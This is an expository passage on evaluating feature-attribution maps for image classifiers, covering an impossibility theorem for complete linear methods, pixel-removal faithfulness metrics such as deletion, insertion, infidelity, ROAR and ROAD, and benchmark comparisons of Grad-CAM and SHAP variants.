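Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how the score would change if a feature changed. For example, would brightening a pixel raise or lower the score?

Two networks that each take a single pixel, f(x) = max(0, x − 1) and h(x) = min(x, 3 − x), both score 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a pixel of brightness 2. Every complete method with a black baseline therefore gives the brighter pixel an attribution of 1 in both networks. But brightening it to 2.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers h to 0.9, so you can't tell from the attribution alone whether making the pixel brighter would raise or lower the score.

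The main theorem generalises this example to methods that are complete and linear. Under two further assumptions, for any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. The first assumption is that the pixel's value can move slightly in both directions, and that some of the baselines lie outside that small range. The second is that, for any two behaviours near the image that the user wants to tell apart, the class of possible models contains functions that behave in each way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption for piecewise linear behaviours.

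"Random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models in the class, that the rule answers "falling". Specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that it answers "rising". The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

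A coin flip, which ignores the model altogether, already reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This is a worst-case result. The attribution, together with the knowledge that the model comes from a rich class, guarantees nothing better than a coin flip. Readings of a particular trained classifier's map may still be right more than half the time. The theorem doesn't compare methods, so it doesn't support Sarpong and Commey's further claim that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. Two methods could agree perfectly on f and h above, and the user would still have to guess.

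The theorem covers exact Shapley values, when missing features take their values from the baselines, and GradientSHAP in the limit of many draws. It does not cover DeepSHAP, which is not linear, as the network that always outputs zero shows, or Grad-CAM, which is not complete in general. Being outside the theorem gives neither method a guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so adding up attributions over a region does not avoid the problem.

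The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, the attributions reveal its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient correctly shows whether a sufficiently small change affects the score, but complete and linear methods are not guaranteed to. With a single baseline, the theorem also does not apply to changes large enough to reach the baseline's value.

A user can also skip the attribution and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose score cannot change faster than its input, and ten pixels that might contain a watermark. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this search is impractical for a whole image.

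A worst-case theorem doesn't show how attributions perform on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, three of them small image collections, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were also close to random guessing on the image datasets. A small change to one pixel often has almost no effect on a classifier, so the image results are weak evidence about heatmaps that people read region by region.

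In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion without assuming completeness. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. For tabular data, they prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative for simpler models, such as functions with small gradients and little curvature, or trees of limited depth.

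The negative result for gradients doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, because the two papers use different criteria. A gradient correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes, but it doesn't show how small they have to be. In the two-pixel network, the gradient for the left pixel at (2, 4) is 3, and darkening that pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3, as predicted. Darkening it by 1 lowers the score only from 1 to 0, because the ReLU keeps it from reaching the predicted −2. If users had a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, they would know how far to trust it. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying information about the model's robustness along with the explanation, but they leave the consequences for image classifiers to future work.

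*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof depends on the Rashomon property, which roughly means that several models fit the data about equally well while relying on different features. The result therefore helps explain why feature rankings can change when someone retrains a classifier, but not why the three methods disagree about one fixed network.

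## How faithfulness is measured by removing pixels

If a map correctly ranks pixels by how much they matter to a network, removing the top-ranked ones should change the class score more than removing others. Most faithfulness metrics use this idea, which doesn't require a doctor's outline or a known right answer.

Faithfulness means how accurately an attribution reflects the model's behaviour on the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) finds that faithfulness metrics differ in three ways: how the explanation is interpreted as a claim about the model, which altered inputs are compared with the original, and how the comparisons are combined into one number. A metric that removes pixels also needs a replacement value to put in their place.

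### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularised the two best-known metrics, deletion and insertion. It proposed them as an alternative to checking maps against boxes people draw around objects.

Deletion takes a network, an image, a map and a replacement value. It replaces the pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the score after each step. If s(k) is the score after k of K steps, the result is the area under the curve:

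deletion = (1/K) × Σ ½ × [ s(k − 1) + s(k) ], summed over k = 1 to K

A small deletion area is better because it means that the score fell quickly. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred canvas and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues use the class probability as the score, which keeps both areas between 0 and 1. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM got 0.123 on deletion and 0.677 on insertion. Their own method, RISE, which hides random parts of the image, did slightly better on both (0.108 and 0.727).

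Deletion tests whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the network's prediction, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* points out that adding the k most important pixels to a blank canvas gives the same image as removing all the others. Insertion is therefore a deletion test that starts with the least important pixels, as long as both use the same replacement value and go through every step.

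In practice, deletion and insertion tests often use different replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels by setting them to a constant, but begin insertion from a blurred copy of the image. They worry that the sharp edges of an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas could make it look like a balloon to the classifier, and blurring softens those edges. They found blurring unsuitable for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

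### Deletion on the two-pixel network

In wiring A, the image (2, 4) has a class score of 1. Grad-CAM's map is (2, 4), so deletion removes the right pixel first. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP with a black baseline give (3, −2), so deletion removes the left pixel first. The table shows the scores before removal, after one pixel and after both:

| Replacement value | Grad-CAM scores | Grad-CAM area | SHAP scores | SHAP area |
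|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1, 5, 0 | 2.75 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Bright (5) | 1, 0, 9 | 2.5 | 1, 10, 9 | 7.5 |

SHAP scores better than Grad-CAM with the black replacement and worse with the bright one, though the network and the maps are the same in both tests. A SHAP map made with a bright baseline would lead to the right pixel being removed first, so it would tie with Grad-CAM in both rows. Each SHAP map scores best when the replacement value matches its own baseline. Grad-CAM has no baseline, and it scores better in the second test only because its order happens to be correct for bright pixels.

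Insertion has the same problem. Starting from a black canvas, the scores are 0, 0, 1 for Grad-CAM and 0, 5, 1 for SHAP, so SHAP does better. Starting from a fully blurred canvas, (3, 3), the scores are 5, 4, 1 for Grad-CAM and 5, 2, 1 for SHAP, so Grad-CAM does better.

The score also depends on whether the metric ranks pixels by signed or absolute value. With the black image and (2, 0) as baselines, the SHAP map is (1.5, −3). If removed pixels are replaced with black, ranking by signed value removes the left pixel first and gives an area of 0.25, while ranking by absolute value removes the right pixel first and gives an area of 2.75.

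Deletion tests can fairly use the map's baseline as the replacement value. A black-baseline map estimates how the classifier's output changes when pixels turn black, and deletion with black pixels tests exactly that. The result is misleading if it is reported as the map's faithfulness in general.

*Back to the Baseline* shows that the best deletion order depends on how the metric alters pixels, even for linear models, where f(x) = Σ w(i) × x(i) + b. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by w(i) × x(i), so the best order ranks pixels by gradient times input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same order. If the metric adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the average change depends only on w(i), and the best order comes from the plain gradient or SmoothGrad. The paper also reports deletion tests on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet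 pictures. The replacement values included constant colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably between them.

### Infidelity

Deletion uses only the order of the pixels, so the maps (3, −2) and (300, −2) get the same result. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, also tests the values:

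infidelity = E[ ( Σ I(i) × φ(i) − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

Here I is a random change that the metric subtracts from the image, φ(i) is the attribution of pixel i per unit of brightness, and E is the average over many changes. The metric takes a network, an image, a map and a rule for sampling the changes, and returns an average squared error, where 0 is best. It tests whether adding up the effects that the map attributes to individual pixels predicts how much the score will change.

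SHAP values are totals, so each must first be divided by its pixel's distance from the baseline. For the image (2, 4) and a black baseline, the SHAP values (3, −2) become (1.5, −0.5). Blacking out the left pixel should lower the score by 3, but it lowers it by 1. Blacking out the right pixel should raise the score by 2, but it raises it by 4. Blacking out both should lower the score by 1, and it does. If these three changes are equally likely, the infidelity is the mean squared error, (4 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 2.7.

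A blank map, which predicts no change, gets (1 + 16 + 1)/3 = 6. Grad-CAM's values have no natural scale, so we would have to choose a factor to multiply them by. In wiring A, the map (2, 4) does worse than the blank map whatever positive factor we choose, because it predicts that blacking out the right pixel lowers the score, when it actually raises it.

The rule for drawing the changes has much the same influence as the replacement value in deletion. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods each have the lowest possible infidelity under a different rule. For the image (2, 4), the best attributions, given as totals except in the third row, are:

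| Change to the image | Best attribution | Method that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Both pixels to black | Any pair that adds up to 1 | Any complete method |
| One pixel to black | (1, −4) | Blacking out one pixel at a time |
| A tiny change to one pixel | (3, −1) per unit of brightness | The gradient |
| Random sets to black, with Shapley weights | (3, −2) | Exact Shapley values |

Under the first rule even (50, −49) gets a perfect result. An infidelity value therefore means little unless the paper also reports the rule.

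For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing random squares. Removing scattered pixels loses little information because the remaining neighbours show roughly what was there, and there are too many possible sets of pixels to test them all.

### Images the network has never seen

Most training sets contain nothing like a photograph with a patch blacked out. If the score falls, the missing pixels may have contained evidence the network relied on, or the network may just be performing poorly on an unfamiliar kind of image.

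Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects had therefore survived, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

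This problem affects insertion more than deletion, because insertion starts from an image filled with replacement values and reaches the real image only at the end. *Back to the Baseline* used the network's internal features to measure how far each altered image lay from familiar ones. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps with very unfamiliar images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from steps with images close to normal ones. Insertion ranked the attribution methods more consistently across replacement values, but the paper suggests this is because it rewards any map that quickly makes the image look familiar again. The fully replaced image isn't a neutral starting point either, since the network still confidently predicted some class for most of the replacements tested.

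Removing pixels in random order is a useful control because it shows how far the score falls when the map isn't used. *endoExplain* (2026) included this control in a test of colonoscopy classifiers. On 172 pictures with high scores, removing the regions marked by five CAM methods lowered the logit by between 0.518 and 1.687 on average. Random removal lowered it by 1.906, so those drops are not good evidence for any of the five methods. Over all 1,000 pictures, HiResCAM was the only one of the five whose removals lowered the average logit (by 0.321), and random removal again lowered it more (by 0.562).

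### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues used their breast scans to test how much the replacement value matters. Blocking attention to a patch, as in their results described earlier, prevents a vision transformer from using it at all, so no replacement colour is needed. They also ran deletion with three ordinary replacements. "Black" and "white" were ten standard deviations below and above the average brightness, outside the range of the test scans, and the third was the darkest value in each scan. These are the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

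| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM hardly differs from a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention blocked, Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.176. Grad-CAM's result barely changes between the two columns, while the random order's result does, which suggests that a few black patches anywhere were enough to disrupt the network. Someone who tried only black patches could have concluded that Grad-CAM's maps were worthless for this classifier.

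The order of the two leading methods also changed. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention strengths with gradients across all layers, was ahead with black patches. Grad-CAM was ahead with the other two colours, and the two tied when attention was blocked. When only the first 30% of the removals counted, Gradient Attention Rollout led again, by 0.110 to 0.117. These gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the study doesn't show that either method is better. The change in the gap to random order is far larger and deserves more weight, although it rests on only 116 test samples.

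Poolpol and colleagues also averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, to make a version that isn't specific to any class. With attention blocked, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. They suggest that class-specific methods do better in such tests partly because their maps are computed for the class being scored. A method based on attention alone doesn't use that class, so comparing it with ordinary Grad-CAM is unfair.

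### Removal with retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem of unfamiliar images by making them familiar. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked fraction t of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

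They repeat this for several fractions between 10% and 90%, with five networks for each fraction. They plot accuracy against t and rate a map as better if accuracy falls more steeply.

Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show the effect of retraining. Only four of its 16 features carried information, and they removed the features in the worst possible order, with those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

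ROAR's results are difficult to interpret because it measures the accuracy of a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That seems reasonable, but a flat accuracy curve is harder to interpret because, as they also point out, the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

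If a network recognised the cecum in the endoscopy pictures only by the green inset, a map that highlighted the inset would be correct. But ROAR would cover the inset in all the training pictures, and the new network would learn to recognise the cecum from the tissue instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct map would get a bad result. ROAR tests whether the highlighted pixels hold information about the class that a network can't find elsewhere in the image, whereas a doctor may want to know what the existing network relies on.

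In the original ROAR experiments, plain gradients and integrated gradients, which GradientSHAP builds on, did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that use the mean square or the variance of gradients across noisy copies of the image did much better. However, later work found that the shape of the removed region can distort ROAR's results.

### How the shape of a mask reveals the class

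Suppose a network classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A network retrained on these pictures can classify them by the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), who give this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found the same leak in real data. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks, black-and-white images that show which pixels a map had selected. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% with the full pictures.

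They use information theory to separate the two sources of accuracy. If C is the class, M the mask and z the altered image, then

info(z; C) = info(C; z | M) + info(C; M) − info(C; M | z)

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, which limits the accuracy of a retrained network. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask alone contains about the class. The third would cancel the second, but it is zero whenever the mask can be worked out from the altered image. This is easy when the replacement colour is constant, and a small network could distinguish replaced pixels from original ones almost without error.

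Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes so that they are hard to see. Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x(p) = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours all have brightness 3 and the diagonal ones 6, the missing pixel gets 2 + 2 = 4. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on each other, and the software solves them together. The method, called noisy linear imputation, also adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact averages.

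ROAD skips the retraining and tests the original network, because the filled images look more natural. It takes the network, a set of test images and their maps, and returns the accuracy at each fraction of pixels removed. It tests whether this network's accuracy depends more on the highlighted pixels than on the rest.

With constant replacement and no retraining, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (a rank correlation of 0.01). Noisy linear imputation raised this correlation to 0.58. It also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

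These are large improvements, but the eight methods were all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU), and did not include Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP. ROAD also still replaces the removed pixels with other values. It fills a large hole with a smooth blend of the colours around its edge, so it may be biased towards maps with a blurred baseline, much as black replacement is biased towards maps with a black one.

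### Patch size and blur

Removing the same number of pixels can do very different amounts of damage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random ways of removing pixels from bird photographs and retrained a network each time. Neither used any information about a model:

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
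| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

ROAR scores a random rectangle as a far better explanation than randomly scattered pixels. A network can recover the information in a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but removing a rectangle can take away the whole object, such as a bird.

Smooth maps remove pixels in blobs and speckled maps remove them in dots, so the same effect can favour smooth maps. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring the maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Across attribution methods, the roughness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Blurring had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth.

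This is a serious problem when comparing Grad-CAM with pixel-level SHAP maps, because Grad-CAM may do better just for being coarse. Song and colleagues did not test SHAP, but they did test integrated gradients, whose maps are similarly speckled. A fairer test averages both maps over the same patches before ranking the patches, and removes random patches of the same size as a control. Averaging also changes the SHAP map, since positive and negative values within a patch partly cancel.

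Deletion and insertion can give their best scores to maps of different coarseness. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size for one attribution method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Sharper maps scored better on deletion, while more spread-out maps scored better on insertion, where extra surrounding detail helps the network recognise an object on a black canvas.

The shape of a patch also affects the measured importance. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* measured the importance of regions in radar images of floods by replacing them. A large square over a narrow stretch of river also covers the banks, so it gives the river a different importance from a patch that follows the water's edge. Smaller patches show more detail, but each has less effect on the score, and halving the width of square patches requires about four times as many model runs.

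### Proposed remedies

For vision transformers, the simplest remedy is to drop patches instead of repainting them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that replaced pixels bias ResNets whatever the replacement, and recommended transformers for this reason. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of partly hidden images that transformers still classified correctly when the hidden patches were dropped, while ResNet-50 mistook them for other plausible classes. Convolutional networks can't drop patches this way, because their filters slide over every position. Dropping patches also can't test which pixels inside a patch matter, so it is of little use for checking the fine detail in a SHAP map.

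*Back to the Baseline* proposes a different replacement image for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that sets all the features in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, leaving the final layer nothing to use. The resulting image removed information while staying closer to familiar images than the other replacements, which generally did only one of the two. But zero activations are also Grad-CAM's implicit reference point at the last layer of ResNet-50. If SHAP maps benefit when their baseline matches the replacement value, Grad-CAM could benefit from this replacement in the same way.

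Another approach is to replace the removed pixels with realistic ones. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) takes them from a paired source image, which keeps the result close to real pictures, but few classifiers have such pairs. A generative model can fill in the missing part instead. *Back to the Baseline* tried this and still found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar. For example, a generator given most of a dog may well fill in the rest of the dog, restoring the information that was removed.

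*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) counts a map as successful only when the prediction changes to one specific, plausible class. Ordinary tests accept a change to any other class, including an absurd one caused by a strange-looking image. The stricter test makes accidental successes less likely, but its result depends on the class chosen, as a SHAP map does when its baselines all come from a single class.

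Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, keep some retraining but do it without using the maps. They fine-tune the network once on images with random parts missing, up to a fraction β of the pixels. Because these masks don't depend on any map, the network can't learn the class from their shape, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method. To test a map, they remove a random part of the highlighted region, never more than a fraction β of the image's pixels, and measure the loss of accuracy. For an image of 50,000 pixels and β = 0.1, the limit is 5,000 pixels, so if a map highlights 20,000, the test removes at most a quarter of them.

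Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding random errors to explanations in controlled steps, so that they knew the correct ranking. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics did on images, text and time series. The ordinary removal test sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. However, F-Fidelity still measures the fine-tuned network, which has been trained to handle missing pixels and may rely on different evidence from the original. Fine-tuning changes a network less than training from scratch, but anyone auditing a classifier already in use would need to check that the fine-tuned and original networks still behave alike on ordinary images.

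## What faithfulness metrics can and cannot decide

Faithfulness metrics can't always settle the choice between a Grad-CAM map and a SHAP map, because which method scores best often depends on the metric. Researchers have tested this, first on one small network and later in large benchmarks.

### Agreement between metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners rank the same candidates alike. Here the images took the place of the examiners and the attribution methods took the place of the candidates. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, they scored DeepSHAP, three other methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network altogether. They measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

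α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of methods, and about 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, and researchers usually want at least 0.65. They also found that the metrics disagreed with each other, and concluded that the metrics were not measuring the same underlying property.

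Alpha can be low even when the metric is sound, because the best map can differ from image to image. In wiring A of the two-pixel network, Grad-CAM ranks the wrong pixel first for the image (2, 4). For (4, 2), its map is (4, 2), which ranks the pixels in the same order as SHAP with a black baseline. Deletion with black pixels therefore correctly rates SHAP higher on the first image and gives a tie on the second.

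Shanklin and colleagues cite *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) for the point that an explanation can count as faithful under one metric and unfaithful under another.

The largest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to photographs, volume scans and 3D point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric, each scored on 50 inputs. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (whether a map stays stable when the input changes slightly) and three measure complexity (whether a few pixels get most of the attribution).

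Klein and colleagues tested whether different metrics' rankings of each method varied less than random rankings would. On images, the rankings varied less in a large majority of cases for GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP and Kernel SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for Score-CAM, DeepLIFT and two other methods. Chance alone would give about 10%. Agreement between metrics does not always mean that a method ranks well, since they mostly agreed that Kernel SHAP was near the bottom.

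Even methods with good overall agreement had outlying results. Across the three image networks, GradientSHAP ranked first of 17 on insertion but 11th on infidelity, and DeepSHAP ranked second and 12th.

Klein and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how the metrics work. Region perturbation replaces whole patches of the image, and it gives high ranks to occlusion, an attribution method that does the same. Metrics that change a few pixels at a time give occlusion low ranks. Insertion, deletion and a similar metric called pixel flipping tend to rank methods alike, so doing well on all three is much weaker evidence than three independent results would be. ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels so that the classifier doesn't see unfamiliar images, correlates negatively with these three metrics.

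### Grad-CAM and SHAP in the benchmarks

These are LATEC's overall ranks on images, out of 14 methods for convolutional networks and 17 for transformers. Rank 1 is best, and tied methods share a rank:

| Method | Faithfulness, convolutional | Robustness, convolutional | Faithfulness, transformer | Robustness, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
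| Grad-CAM | 3 | 2 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 13 | 13 | 15 | 17 |

Klein and colleagues recommend trying GradientSHAP first, and theirs is the largest benchmark that supports it. They also warn against expecting one SHAP method to behave like another.

The ranks depend on debatable settings, though. LATEC kept only positive attributions so that all methods could be compared with Grad-CAM. A SHAP map of (3, −2) would become (3, 0), which hides that the second pixel counts against the class. Kernel SHAP got only 10 samples to estimate values for patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 196 such patches, so Kernel SHAP's low rank may mostly reflect sampling error. Grad-CAM's ranks on transformers come from one of many possible ways to adapt it.

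Klein and colleagues also adjusted a metric's settings when its scores barely distinguished the methods. This makes the rankings easier to read but may exaggerate how much the methods differ.

A 2026 workshop paper, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. It included no SHAP method, so integrated gradients is the closest relative of GradientSHAP in the results. The table shows four of the datasets, all with a ResNet-50. High insertion areas and low deletion areas are better:

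| Dataset | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, integrated gradients | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.320 | 0.165 | 0.055 |
| Skin lesions | 0.222 | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.101 |
| Blood cells | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.029 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.474 | 0.832 | 0.411 | 0.801 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM was the best of the 11 methods on insertion and the worst on deletion. On breast ultrasound, the order was reversed. Most of the other methods had areas under the curve above 0.7 on both breast ultrasound tests, which suggests that the network gives a high score even to images with most of their content missing. If so, the breast results reflect how the network handles damaged images more than they reflect the maps.

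The benchmark also averages each method's rank over six metrics. Grad-CAM's average on ImageNet is 4.5, second only to guided backpropagation, but its individual ranks are 1, 1, 1, 3, 10 and 11. Two of the six metrics have identical results in the published table. Counting them as one metric worsens Grad-CAM's average to 5.2 and puts it in a tie for third place.

### Uninformative maps with good scores

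One way to test a metric is to give it a map that contains no information about the network. Fake-CAM, which Poppi, Cornia and colleagues devised in 2021, has the value 1 everywhere except for a 0 in one corner, whatever the image, network or class.

Fake-CAM does well on average drop, a metric that multiplies the image by the map, which darkens pixels with low values, and measures the percentage by which the class score falls. A small drop is supposed to show that the map kept everything important. Multiplying by Fake-CAM changes only one corner pixel, so the drop is close to zero, which is almost a perfect result. A companion metric counts how often the score rises after masking. A change this small can raise the score about as often as it lowers it, so Fake-CAM can do well on this metric too.

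In the two-pixel network, multiplying the image (2, 4) by a map of (1, 1) leaves it unchanged, so the score drops by 0%. Grad-CAM's map in wiring A, scaled to a maximum of 1, is (0.5, 1). It changes the image to (1, 4), whose score is 0, so the drop is 100%. Grad-CAM's map is poor here, but the uniform map has a smaller drop only because it removes nothing from the image.

Both metrics are still in use, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports them alongside insertion and deletion. Insertion and deletion are harder to game this way because they restore or remove a fixed number of pixels at each step, and a nearly uniform map gives no useful ranking of the pixels.

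Axioms do not rule out uninformative maps either. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a map that gives every pixel an equal share of the score satisfies completeness and implementation invariance.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, ran 14 metrics on nine real methods and three uninformative dummy methods, such as random maps. They used the dummies to expose metrics with unreliable rankings. Some pairs of metrics were also so highly correlated that using both may be redundant.

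*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) tested classifiers of satellite and aerial images. On two of its three datasets, random maps scored better than every real method on a robustness metric called average sensitivity. Robustness is separate from faithfulness, so a benchmark that averages the two can raise a map's score for being stable even when the map has nothing to do with the network.

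### One property or several

Shanklin and colleagues argue that many disagreements between metrics are not measurement errors. They define a metric by the three choices from the previous section: which altered inputs it compares with the original, how it assesses each comparison (what change in the score counts in the map's favour), and how it combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Infidelity, for example, subtracts random perturbations from the input, assesses each by the squared difference between the predicted and actual change in the score, and takes the mean.

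Comprehensiveness measures how far the classifier's score falls after removing the features that the explanation ranks highest, so a large value is better. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls after keeping only those features, so a small value is better.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features that are each on or off, and a score of 20 when all are on. Infidelity turns off one feature at a time, while the other two metrics use each map's top two features:

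| Map | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Turning off the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the map (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of zero. But the score is only 1 when just its top two features are on, so it has the worst sufficiency. The map (2, 1, 4, 3) has the best comprehensiveness because removing its top two features leaves that same pair. The metrics disagree even though turning on a feature never lowers the score.

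Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation should be accurate about the model, but an attribution map does not come with a definite claim to check. The map could be read as a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the few that matter most. The choice of metric determines which of these is tested, so people have to justify that choice by what they will use the explanation for.

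The opposing view is that there is one property to measure and some metrics measure it badly. *Back to the Baseline* takes roughly this position. It treats the changing deletion rankings as a defect and looks for a replacement image that makes the metric reliable. It also tests SRG, a metric other researchers had proposed to make rankings more consistent, and finds that SRG does not fully solve the problem once more methods and replacement values are included.

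Shanklin and colleagues argue that because their framework reproduces each metric exactly, the metrics must define different quantities rather than measure one quantity with different errors. This argument is weak, because different quantities can measure the same thing, as the length of a mercury column and the resistance of a wire both measure temperature. The stronger argument is that nobody can check a map's accuracy without first deciding what the map should show. In the four-feature example, the metrics disagree even though there is no noise and no unfamiliar image.

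Measurement error explains other disagreements. If two people agree to test the effect of removing an object, but one replaces it with something that confuses the network, they have a measurement problem, and a better replacement can help. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of reference input can be a matter of definition in one setting and of measurement in another.

### Questions that a metric can settle

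A metric can show whether removing patches in the order a map ranks them beats removing equally sized patches in random order, as in Poolpol and colleagues' comparison on breast scans. LATEC ranks real methods against each other without addressing how faithful each one is in general, so the top-ranked method may still produce poor maps. An edge detector is a harder control than a random order. A SHAP map that beats random removal but not the edge detector may only be finding outlines.

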